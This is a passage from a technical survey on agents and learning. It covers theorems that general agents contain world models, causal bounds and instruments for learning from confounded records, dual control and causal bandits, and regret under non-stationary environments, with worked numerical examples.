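Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything about how likely any single transition is. To open a door in one step, a robot needs to know only which button is most likely to work, not whether that button works 30% or 90% of the time. The agent in the 2024 theorems also makes just one decision, but an observer can measure what it knows against the known probability q. In the 2025 theorem, the observer uses the number of repetitions in a long goal instead.

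Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the recovery method still found the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had mastered. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in small environments.

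### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem requires an agent that never randomises and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. An agent that randomises must have a failure rate below one half, because otherwise it could choose between any two goals by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The observer looks for the point where the agent's preferred first move changes. For the lift, with a failure rate of 0.2, the bound on the error rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

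Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. A huge number of possible sequences satisfy "at most 30 openings in 100 calls", but the observer can instead have the robot choose between two streaks. If the door opens with probability 0.3, two openings in a row have a 9% chance, six failures in a row have a 12% chance, and seven have an 8% chance. An ideal robot would therefore rather attempt six failures than two openings, and two openings than seven failures. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability is between 0.295 and 0.318.

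The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an environment where all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. The best policy for the goals in the proof is to choose the first move correctly and then move at random until the required events have happened, so only the first move reflects the agent's knowledge. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

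### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone who knows the agent's policy can calculate the model from it. The agent need not store the model in a readable form or use it to plan. A table that lists the right guess for every shift would count. Richens and colleagues state this limit and make no claim about what an agent knows in any deeper sense.

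Part of the disagreement with Brooks is therefore about words. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that "world model" is loosely defined, and that some uses of it include policies that merely imply a model. Brooks argued that a designer need not build in an explicit representation. The theorems do not contradict that, but they rule out a capable agent whose behaviour carries no information about how its environment works. Training a capable agent therefore requires data from which that information can be learned.

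"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, makes a similar claim but proves much less. According to Richens and colleagues, its good regulator theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model. But a heater that is always on also responds this way, and its behaviour contains no information about the room. The newer theorems avoid this weakness because they recover probabilities that anyone can check against the environment.

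The two newer theorems also recover different kinds of model. The 2025 theorem gives the probability of each next state after each action, which is enough for planning but need not show how variables within a state affect each other. A robot might predict perfectly how often the bacterium and the inflammation will appear together tomorrow without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

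### Learners that adapt without a causal model

The theorems apply to agents with low regret after every shift, a standard that many robust systems don't meet. In the earlier hospital example, predicting the length of a stay from severity alone gives an error of 1 at every hospital, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. But at the hospital with a daily rate of 4, a predictor given the rate could use the room charge to reduce the error to 0.06. The severity-only predictor's regret there is 0.94, so it can do without the information that a low-regret agent must have under the theorems. Similarly, a robust controller guarantees that the state shrinks, but not that it shrinks as fast as it could under a controller designed with the plant's parameters known.

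A system can also do without a causal model by learning afresh after each shift. Suppose the mouse program receives 1,000 newly labelled mice after every intervention and guesses the most common label among them. It will have very low regret every time, though it stores only the latest rate of inflammation and nothing about whether the bacterium matters. The 2024 theorems still apply in one sense, because the labels from all the shifted colonies together determine the causal model. However, that information is in the new data, which the program discards each time.

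Richens and Everitt mainly consider agents that must act well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment with known effects, and who cannot experiment with random decisions. The doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other. A learner that is allowed some mistakes after each change in the environment can use feedback instead of this knowledge, as the online learners do.

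Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred makes the conclusion stronger, because an agent that has to work out the shift for itself faces a harder task and so needs at least as much knowledge. The restriction on decisions is a more serious limitation, since it excludes every system whose actions change what happens next, such as autopilots and advertising engines. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to such systems but have not proved it. The 2025 theorem does cover agents that act on their environment, but only if the environment's probabilities stay fixed, so neither theorem covers a system that both acts on its environment and adapts as that environment changes.

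### Smaller sets of shifts

The 2024 theorems also require an agent to perform well under all local interventions on all the relevant variables, which few real systems need to do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, and leave the details to future work.

How much causal knowledge an adaptive system needs depends on the shifts it faces. Suppose the laboratory only induces inflammation in a share of the mice and never manipulates the bacterium. Both theories give the same rate of inflammation after every such shift, so the program can make the best guess each time without knowing which theory is true. It needs only the overall rate of 35%, which is in the records.

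This suggests a test for any set of shifts. When two causal models fit the same source data, the agent needs information that tells them apart if and only if no single policy has low enough regret under both. To prove that a particular causal link is necessary, a researcher would have to show that no model without the link allows the same decisions.

Whether the system needs a causal model also depends on how much regret is acceptable. Suppose the laboratory always clears the bacterium and then induces inflammation in a share q of the mice. A program that switches its prediction at q = 0.31 is never more than about 10 percentage points below the best accuracy, whichever theory is true. If users can accept that loss, the program doesn't need to contain the direction of causation, but it does if they allow only 5 points. If the laboratory may also give the bacterium to every mouse, a program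 without the direction can't guarantee a loss within even 10 points.

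## Whether observation is enough or the system must experiment

A learner can seek causal knowledge in records of what others have done, or it can experiment. Records are easier to obtain, but confounders can distort them. Experiments remove the confounding, but they force the learner to make some choices that are worse than the best one available. In the clinic from the first section, choosing each patient's treatment by coin toss would cure 65%, 5 percentage points less than giving everyone A. The doctors' habits also cured 65%, so the coin would leave the overall cure rate unchanged. But the rate would fall by 3 points for severe patients and rise by 3 points for mild ones.

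### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns questions at three levels, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls seeing, doing and imagining. For the clinic, a question about seeing is how many patients on A recover, a question about doing is how many would recover if everyone got A, and a question about imagining is whether a patient who died on A would have lived on B. A structural causal model determines the answers to all three because it defines each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and unobserved random inputs.

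For a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher level. Complete data from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher one. The theorem states that almost no model has such a collapse, in the sense that if each model is represented as a point in a region of many-dimensional space, the points where any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero. If the true model were drawn at random from a smooth distribution over that region, the probability of a collapse would therefore be zero.

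The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Observation alone never settles every question about the effects of interventions, whatever the true model is. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% among both treated and untreated patients. The treatment may have no effect. It may also be that a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, and that doctors never treat them, based on something the doctors don't record. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate to 75%.

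Experiments leave questions open too. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example in which half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated. The treatment decides every patient's outcome, because half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, but the trial results would look the same if the treatment affected nobody. Ibeling and Icard also prove a version of the theorem that needs no notion of volume. It implies that no amount of data can verify any assumption strong enough to derive such individual effects from experiments in general.

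The theorem only rules out answering every causal question from records without assumptions, but a learner usually needs to answer just one question and can make some assumptions. For the clinic, records of severity are enough if severity is the only confounder.

### Steering and probing with the same input

If the learner can't decide from the records, it has to experiment while it does its job. Alexander Feldbaum's dual control is the general theory of this problem. Each input steers the plant and also determines what the controller will learn from the plant's response. In Santamaría and Ram's terms, actions have to be both "directors" and "investigators".

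One example is a plant that follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + buₜ + dₜ, where b is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the cost is the sum of the squared states. The state starts at 0, and the load d is known to be 0 in the first step and 10 in the second. A controller that doesn't account for the value of information applies no input in the first step, because any input would move the state away from 0. In the second step the sign of b is still unknown, and the expected cost of an input u is 100 + u², so the controller again applies no input and the state ends at 10. A first input of 0.1 would have moved the state to 0.1 or −0.1 and revealed b, and the controller could then have cancelled the load and returned the state to 0. The total cost would have been 0.01 instead of 100. If the measurements were noisy, the first input would have to be larger or last longer to reveal b.

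Finding the best probe in general is much harder. The controller has to minimise its present cost plus the expected cost of all later steps, allowing for what it will learn along the way. It therefore has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as the plant's future states. With ten possible inputs and ten possible measurements per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of ten steps, and each may require a different next input. Santamaría and Ram note that the exact solution is intractable except in a few special cases. One is the slot-machine problem, which Gittins indices solve.

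Practical controllers use approximations, and *Probabilistic control* warns that these generally lose some core features of the exact solution, such as its caution or exploration. An approximate controller can also overestimate the value of probing and do worse than one that never probes. Persistent excitation avoids the need to calculate that value, but it excites the system enough to identify every parameter, including those that would not change any decision.

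### The bounds that records place on an effect

Records can reduce the amount of probing even when they are confounded. To see how, split the patients whom A would cure into those who got A and those who didn't:

P(cured | do(A)) = P(got A and was cured) + P(did not get A but A would have cured them).

The records contain the first term. Nobody can observe the second, but it lies between zero and the share of patients who did not get A. In the clinic, 290 of 1,000 patients got A and were cured, and 500 did not get A, so A's true cure rate is between 0.29 and 0.79. B's is between 0.36 and 0.86. The true rates, 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, are inside these intervals, but the intervals overlap too much to show which treatment is better.

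Such intervals can never prove that one treatment is strictly better. The upper bound on A's cure rate is at least the share of patients who did not get A. The lower bound on B's cure rate is the share of all patients who got B and were cured, none of whom got A. So A's upper bound is never below B's lower bound, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

The bounds are still useful because they are narrow for treatments the doctors gave often. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients had received B and half of those recovered. B's cure rate is then between 0.45 and 0.55. With 1,000 records, sampling error might raise the upper bound to about 0.58. The records reveal very little about A, whose interval is 0.9 wide. But if a learner gives A to some patients and finds that it cures 70%, which is above B's upper bound, it may need few or no trials of B before dropping it.

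Partly random variation in treatment can narrow the intervals enough to show which treatment is better. Suppose the rota assigns patients at random to one of two doctors. One gives A to 90% of her patients, and 64% of all her patients get A and recover. The other gives B to 90% of his, and 53% of all his patients get B and recover. Both doctors see the same mix of patients, so bounds calculated from either doctor's patients apply to all patients. A's recovery rate is therefore between 0.64 and 0.74 and B's is between 0.53 and 0.63, so A is better. The rota is an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. It works like a trial in which some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2020) recounts that Balke and Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds for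 that case in 1994.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, make the strongest recent case for learning from observation alone. They combine records from several places, none of which would be enough by itself. Besides instruments, they use proxies, which are measured traces of a hidden confounder. They also use negative controls, variables that the treatment is known not to affect, so any correlation between the two reveals confounding. They use all of these to estimate the effects in a new place, then choose the policy with the best worst case across the estimates consistent with the data. For linear models of limited size, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. But the records can't confirm that an instrument is connected with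 the outcome only through the treatment. If the better doctor in the example also gave better aftercare, the conclusion about A could be wrong.

### An algorithm that uses the ceilings

*Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) builds causal bounds into an algorithm for bandit problems. In these problems, such as the earlier slot machines, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The usual approach is optimistic. The learner calculates an upper confidence bound for each treatment, which is the highest cure rate still plausible given that treatment's results, and gives the next patient the treatment with the highest bound. An untested treatment has a high bound, so the learner tries it, and the bound falls if the results are poor.

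Suppose a treatment has cured a share p of the n patients who got it so far. In the version that Zhang and Bareinboim adapt, its upper confidence bound at round t is roughly the largest q for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln t.

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cure rates p and q. Their algorithm, B-kl-UCB, replaces this bound with the ceiling from the records whenever the ceiling is lower.

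This small change can prevent most of the cures lost to experimenting. The best treatment's upper bound is nearly always at least its true cure rate. If B's ceiling is below that rate, B can have the highest bound only in the rare rounds when the best treatment's bound falls below its true rate. Suppose A cures 70% of patients and B cures 50%. Over 10,000 patients, the ordinary algorithm gives B to roughly (ln 10,000)/0.087, or 106, of them and loses about 21 cures. With B's ceiling at 55%, this loss almost disappears.

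Let Δ be the gap between an option's expected reward and that of the best option. Ordinary regret is of order (ln T)/Δ, summed over all the inferior options. With causal bounds, the sum leaves out options whose ceilings are below the best expected reward. Gong, You and Zhang (2023) also find this in *Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds*. Whatever the gaps are, the regret bound is of order √(KT ln T) for K remaining options, so reducing 100 advertisements to 9 cuts the bound by a factor of 3.3.

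A causal graph can rule out options without any records. With ten binary variables that the learner can set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone, there are 59,049 possible interventions. If the graph shows that only three of the variables directly cause the outcome, and there are no hidden confounders, the learner needs to compare only the eight ways of setting those three.

### When an inclination carries information

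In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl showed that a learner can exploit a hidden confounder. If an unrecorded factor affects what a decision-maker is inclined to do, that inclination is evidence about the factor.

Suppose half of all patients have an unrecorded trait. Treatment A cures 80% of those with the trait and 40% of the others, and treatment B does the reverse. A trial finds that each treatment cures 60%, so an ordinary bandit algorithm gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Now suppose doctors sense the trait but misinterpret it, and lean towards the wrong treatment for 75% of patients. If they follow their inclination, 50% of patients recover, compared with 70% if they always choose the other treatment.

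The learner notes which treatment the doctor intends to give before choosing one itself, at first partly at random. It keeps separate results for each pair of intention and treatment, and for each intention it comes to prefer the treatment that works best. It therefore maximises E[Yₓ | X = x′], the expected outcome of treatment x among patients for whom the doctor intended x′, instead of E[Y | do(x)]. *Structural causal bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) describes maximising E[Y | do(x)] as dominated by this strategy. With enough data, using the intention can't do worse, because the learner is free to ignore it, but the learner has more averages to estimate.

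The expected outcome of A for patients who would otherwise have got B is a counterfactual, so it belongs to the level of imagining. The learner can still measure it, because the doctor forms an intention before the learner sets the treatment. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, extend this idea to other counterfactual actions and caution that a counterfactual may be clearly defined mathematically but impossible to test. The method also needs the intention to depend on something unrecorded. If a program's intention is a fixed function of the recorded data, it gives the learner no new information.

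### When old data do harm

Many learners start with old data and continue to learn after deployment, which researchers call offline-to-online learning. A learner that treats the old data as its own experimental results can do worse than one with no data. Suppose it starts from the clinic's raw records, with cure rates of 58% for A and 72% for B, and gives each new patient the treatment with the higher average. B really cures 60%, so its average falls towards 60% but almost certainly stays above 58%. The learner then never tries A again and loses 10 cures per hundred patients for as long as it runs. An optimistic algorithm would eventually return to A, but only after giving B to well over a thousand patients. The causal bounds for the same records are too wide to help the learner but do not harm it.

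A learner may know a limit on the bias in its old data. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a limit may help little. In the paper's setting, the expected reward of each option is a weighted sum of its d features. The learner knows the old weights exactly and knows that the new ones are within a distance ρ of them, but its worst-case regret over T rounds is still at least of order min(ρT, √(dT)). Without old data, the order would be √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 features and 10,000 rounds, the old data therefore improve the worst-case order only if ρ is below about 0.1.

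The limit is so weak because it doesn't specify which weights have changed. Records from another hospital may be reliable about how age affects recovery but misleading about a new drug. Han and colleagues let the user set a separate limit for each direction in the space of weights. Their algorithm calculates two upper confidence bounds for every option, one from new data only and one that also uses the old data, and takes the smaller. If both bounds are valid, the smaller is too, so the learner can gain from old data and otherwise keeps the ordinary guarantee. But if the user sets the limits too low, the bound that uses old data may be wrong and the theorem no longer applies. Han and colleagues also give a version that estimates the limits during deployment, with its own regret guarantee, but they concede that the limits can't be identified from the learner's own results without further assumptions.

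A causal graph is one source of such assumptions. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2025) imagine designing heart treatment in Boston with data from Houston, where unrecorded habits such as diet and exercise may differ, so the best drug in one city could be inferior in the other. Their learner uses a selection diagram to work out which parts of the Houston data still apply, then uses those parts to set a ceiling on each treatment's effect in Boston. Their 2026 paper corrects some of the earlier paper's statements, algorithms and proofs, and its regret guarantee holds only if the bounds from the old data are valid. It also covers partly known graphs, for which the learner keeps every intervention that could be the best under at least one graph that fits the data.

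The algorithm in *Causal Bandit over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) works without a known causal graph and uses experiments to check estimates made from observations. For each intervention, it makes many estimates of the effect from the records, each adjusting for a different set of variables, and compares them with trial results. It discards the estimates that disagree with the trials and pools the rest with the trial data. In the clinic example, about 60 trial patients on A are enough to distinguish the raw cure rate of 58% from the adjusted 70% at the usual two standard errors. The learner can then use all the records too.

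Suppose the learner collects m experimental and n observational samples per round and has K possible interventions. With no hidden confounders, the regret of Zhao and Zhou's algorithm is of order √(T ln T/(m + n)). An ordinary algorithm's regret is larger by a factor of √K, which is 10 for 100 interventions, even if all m + n of its samples come from experiments. If hidden confounders leave K₁ interventions without a valid adjustment, the regret of Zhao and Zhou's algorithm has a second term of order √(K₁T ln T/m), which more observation can't reduce. The theorem assumes linear relations with normally distributed noise and many earlier records. It also assumes that every invalid adjustment is wrong by at least some fixed amount, since a slightly wrong one could go undetected for a long time.

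Sometimes a new study can measure what the old records left out. Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao (2025), in *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine*, assume this for clinical trials that adapt as results arrive. They correct the old estimates for hidden confounding and use them as the prior for Thompson sampling, while the newly measured variables start with a vague prior. Their method had lower regret than starting without the old data, but they tested it only in simulations, one built from real data on heart risk. A trial that overlooked an important confounder would not have this advantage.

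### Learning how to experiment by watching

A system that only observes during training may still learn how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn a strategy from records of other people's experiments and apply it once it can act. For example, a system might study recordings of technicians who change one dial at a time, note the effect and then leave the useful dial at its best setting. Given a machine with unfamiliar dials, it could use the same procedure to find out which one matters.

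This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The system learns how to experiment from recordings that contain somebody else's interventions, but it must still make its own interventions before drawing any conclusion about the new machine.

The system needs recordings of people who didn't know the answer and went about finding it. If it imitated experts who already knew the answer, like the system in the game with the prize and the frog, it would learn to act without gathering evidence. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in the training data helped. Text written by people contains many explanations of why somebody ran a test, so it is plausible that language models pick up some experimental strategies from text alone. But the researchers leave open whether their result holds outside their simplified environments. They expect systems with active training, or with better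 corrections for confounding, to learn strategies that generalise more widely.

### How much experiment is enough

Mathematics can determine how much a learner needs to experiment under stated assumptions. As with the earlier test for causal knowledge, the learner needs no experiments if one action is close enough to the best in every causal model that fits the records and the assumptions. Otherwise, it has to rule out models until one action is close enough to the best in all those that remain. A theorem would have to give the smallest number of trials needed to do this and an algorithm that needs no more. The lower bound of Han and colleagues partly answers this question for linear rewards.

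Whether an experiment is worthwhile also depends on how many people will benefit. If one of two treatments has a cure rate higher by Δ, finding out which takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. About half of these use the worse treatment and lose Δ cures each on average, so the experiment loses on the order of 1/Δ cures. Guessing loses ΔT/2 cures on average over T patients. Ignoring constants, the experiment is worthwhile if Δ is greater than 1/√T. The difference must therefore be at least about 1 percentage point to justify an experiment when there are 10,000 patients to treat, and about 10 points when there are 100.

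In practice people mostly disagree about the assumptions, such as whether the records include every important confounder, and no proof can resolve that. Treatments that have both old records and a later randomised trial could provide evidence. Researchers could apply each method to the records alone and count how often the trial showed the treatment it chose to be worse by more than a tolerable amount. A low count in some branch of medicine would justify smaller trials there, but only while that branch stayed much the same, because a learner in a changing environment has to repeat some of its experiments.

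## How fast the environment may change

A learner in a changing environment has to keep replacing its old data. The faster the environment changes, the less data it can use at any one time, and this limits its accuracy however long it runs. The limit is easiest to calculate for a learner that only predicts.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a learner trains a classifier on the latest w examples, while the distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation distance. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with nine features, d is 10. Ignoring constants, the error measured on the window differs from the current true error by at most

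√(d/w) + wΔ.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is staleness, the distance the distribution may have moved since the oldest example. The two are equal at w = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), where each is (dΔ)^(1/3). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 4,600 examples and each term is about 0.05. A window ten times shorter raises the sampling error to 0.15, and one ten times longer raises the staleness to 0.46. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) credits this rate to a 1998 paper by Philip Long and notes that it is the best possible. Because of the cube root, the drift must slow down eightfold to halve the error.

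A learner that doesn't know Δ can't use this formula, and it usually can't estimate Δ because it gets only one example from each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating the drift. It starts with only the latest example and doubles the window until a test fails. For a window of w examples, the test compares each classifier's average loss on the latest w examples with its average loss on the latest 2w. If the two averages differ by more than four times the sampling error for any classifier, the algorithm stops, because the distribution has almost certainly moved by more than the sampling error within the last 2w examples.

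For example, suppose a road was blocked 10% of the time until 1,000 hours ago and has been blocked 50% of the time since, and that the sampling error over w hours is 1/√w. The averages over the latest 512 and 1,024 hours are about 50% and 49%, so the learner moves to the longer window. The average over the latest 2,048 hours is 30%. The difference of about 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.125, so the learner keeps the 1,024-hour window, in which only 24 hours are out of date.

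With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If the distribution never changes, the learner does almost as well as one that uses all the data. The constant is not small, because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. The examples must also be independent, and the learner must find the largest difference over all classifiers, which can be hard when the classifiers are complex.

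### When the learner sees only what it chose

A learner that sees only the results of the actions it chooses may miss a change in the environment. Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients and B cures 50%, until a new strain of the disease raises B's cure rate to 90%. A learner with full feedback, which sees how both treatments would work on each patient, would soon notice. But a clinic that gives everyone A sees no change, because A still cures 70%. To detect such changes, the clinic has to keep giving B to some patients indefinitely, even though fewer of them will be cured while B is worse.

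Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much regret this causes. Let μₜᵏ be the expected reward of option k in round t, between 0 and 1. The variation budget V limits the total change:

Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁ᵏ − μₜᵏ| ≤ V.

With K options, the lowest dynamic regret that any learner can guarantee is of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. The table leaves out K and all constants. Its first row uses the usual √T for an unchanging environment.

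| V | Regret over 10,000 rounds | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 464 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2,154 | 0.22 |

Per round, the regret is the cube root of the average drift V/T, the same dependence on drift as in prediction.

To prove the lower bound, Besbes and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of L rounds. In each block, one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by ε = 1/√L, a gap too small for the learner to identify the best option reliably before the block ends. The learner loses on the order of εL = √L per block, or T/√L in total. Each new block adds ε to the total variation, which comes to T/L^(3/2), so the shortest blocks that the variation budget V allows have L = (T/V)^(2/3). The total loss is on the order of V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and V = 1, there are about 22 blocks of 464 rounds, and the learner loses about 22 in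 each.

The simple policy Rexp3 matches this rate. It runs Exp3, an algorithm that picks options at random, with higher probability for those with higher estimated rewards, and restarts it from scratch every L rounds. Exp3's static regret is of order √L in each block, or T/√L in total. The best fixed option in a block can also earn less than the best option in each round, which adds at most about 2LV to the regret over all blocks. Balancing T/√L against LV gives the same block length as in the lower bound.

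*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that upper confidence bound methods achieve the best possible order of regret whether they restart periodically, use a sliding window of recent results, or give results less weight as they age.

For a given total change V, the hardest environments change often and by small amounts. If the rewards stay constant except at a few jumps, which divide the T rounds into N stretches, the best possible regret is of order √(NT). With a single jump of size 1 in 10,000 rounds, this gives a regret of about 141, compared with 464 for frequent small changes with the same V. A large jump is also easier to detect than many small steps.

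### Changing rewards and changing transitions

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which state the environment enters next, so both the rewards and the transition probabilities can change. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate budget for each, and add up the largest changes from one episode to the next. They start from RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm published in 2022. If V is the sum of the two budgets, its regret is of order

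(SAV)^(1/3) H T^(2/3),

up to logarithms, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The exponents of V and T are the same as for bandits, but the other factors can be large. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the bound is below the trivial limit of T only after about 20,000V steps, ignoring constants.

RestartQ-UCB restarts on a fixed schedule and resets every estimated value to the highest possible one, so the learner has to explore everything again. Nonaka and colleagues propose a partial restart, which raises each estimate only by the most that the budgets allow the true value to have changed. They also propose restarting only when it seems worthwhile. Suppose relearning takes 100 episodes and yields a total reward of 20, the best 100 episodes so far yielded 100, and the latest 100 yielded 60. With 1,000 episodes left, restarting should yield 20 + 9 × 100 =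 920 and carrying on should yield 600, so the learner restarts. With 200 left, either choice should yield 120, and the learner carries on.

In two simulated environments, these kinds of restarts reduced regret by 74% and 91% compared with RestartQ-UCB. But the restart rule uses only the rewards the learner receives, so it won't trigger a restart if another route becomes better while the learner's usual route stays just as good.

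Old data can also make a learner too confident. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that model a machine with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty shrinks with every nearby observation, however old, because the model assumes that the machine never changes. A valid error bound therefore needs an extra term for the drift since the oldest observation in use. Discarding old data, through resets or a sliding window, keeps this term small. Iten and colleagues rapidly weakened the force available to control a simulated pendulum. The learners that discarded old data recovered, but the one that kept all its data did not.

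### Learners that do not know the budget

The best block or window length depends on the budget V, which a learner seldom knows. One remedy, called bandit-over-bandit, treats the candidate window lengths as options in a second bandit problem. In a simulation in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), bandit-over-bandit had much lower regret than a sliding-window algorithm when V was unknown. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* to choose restart schedules for a seller that sees only the revenue from the price it posted.

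The second layer has to learn too, which can be expensive. Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*, consider options whose states keep changing when nobody chooses them, such as wireless channels. With a known budget, their bound over T episodes is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). With J candidate budgets, it becomes

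(V + 2T/J)^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √(TJ).

For T = 10,000 and V = 1, the best J is about 200, and the bound rises from 464 to about 3,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes a method called MASTER to avoid this loss. This black-box method works with any algorithm that works in an unchanging environment and produces suitably optimistic estimates of the best reward. MASTER starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random times and for varying durations. If the algorithm's regret is of order √T, a block of 1,024 rounds contains eight 16-round copies on average. In each round, the shortest scheduled copy makes the choice while the others pause. Because fresh copies explore again, they can discover options that have improved.

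MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests detects a change. One test detects improvement by checking whether a copy's average reward is well above an earlier optimistic estimate, and the other detects decline by checking whether rewards are well below the estimates. Wei and Luo's regret bound has the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors, even among learners that know V and N.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, object that the tests hardly ever detect anything. The first test requires a difference of at least

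54(log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ)/√T,

where δ is the permitted failure probability. For T = 10,000 this is more than 70, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no difference can exceed 1. Both tests can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion. With Wei and Luo's own settings for two options, T must be at least 143 billion, or about 4,500 years at one decision per second. Until then MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound is also larger than T, and so guarantees nothing, for T up to 4 × 10¹⁴.

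Users could lower these thresholds, which may come from cautious constants in the proof. That might work in practice, but the proof would then no longer limit false alarms. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, add that a recently discovered error invalidates MASTER's published proof. If they are right, MASTER's guarantee is currently unproven at any horizon.

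An alternative, DAL, combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with forced checks and a change detector. At regular intervals, it tries every option in a chosen set and records the results. The detector splits each option's record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. If any difference is too large to be due to chance, DAL erases everything and starts again.

Suppose DAL checks each treatment on one patient in every 40. While B's cure rate is 20 percentage points lower, the clinic loses 50 cures per 10,000 patients to these checks. When B's cure rate rises to 90%, a detector that needs 40 new results from B takes 1,600 patients to respond, and the clinic loses about 310 cures in that time. Checking four times as often reduces this loss to about 70 cures but raises the loss from checks to 200 per 10,000 patients.

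The 2026 paper reports that DAL had lower regret than rival methods, including some that are given the amount of change in the environment, in nine kinds of bandit problem. However, DAL's regret theorem covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. For gradual drift, the paper gives conditions under which DAL should do well and tests them in experiments.

### What adaptation costs without noise

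The learner would have to keep checking even if every result were exact. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, a preprint from October, separates the cost of checking from the cost of noise. Let Q limit the sum over all rounds of the largest reward variance. If the learner knows Q and V, the best possible regret is of order

K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V),

up to one logarithmic factor and never more than T. The four terms are the costs of trying each option once, estimating constant rewards, following drift through noise, and checking for unseen improvements. For two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the total is about 580 with the most noise possible and still about 143 with none.

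The learner loses less by checking other options when the budget V is small and known. Without noise, it can drop any option that starts more than 2V below the best, because that option can never overtake the best one. The remaining options are never more than 4V behind. With V = 0.01, the last term is only 1.4.

A learner that has no information about whether the environment will change must trade immediate reward against detecting a change sooner. Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives 0.25, but option 2 may rise to 0.75 at an unknown time. The learner checks option 2 at random times until it detects the rise.

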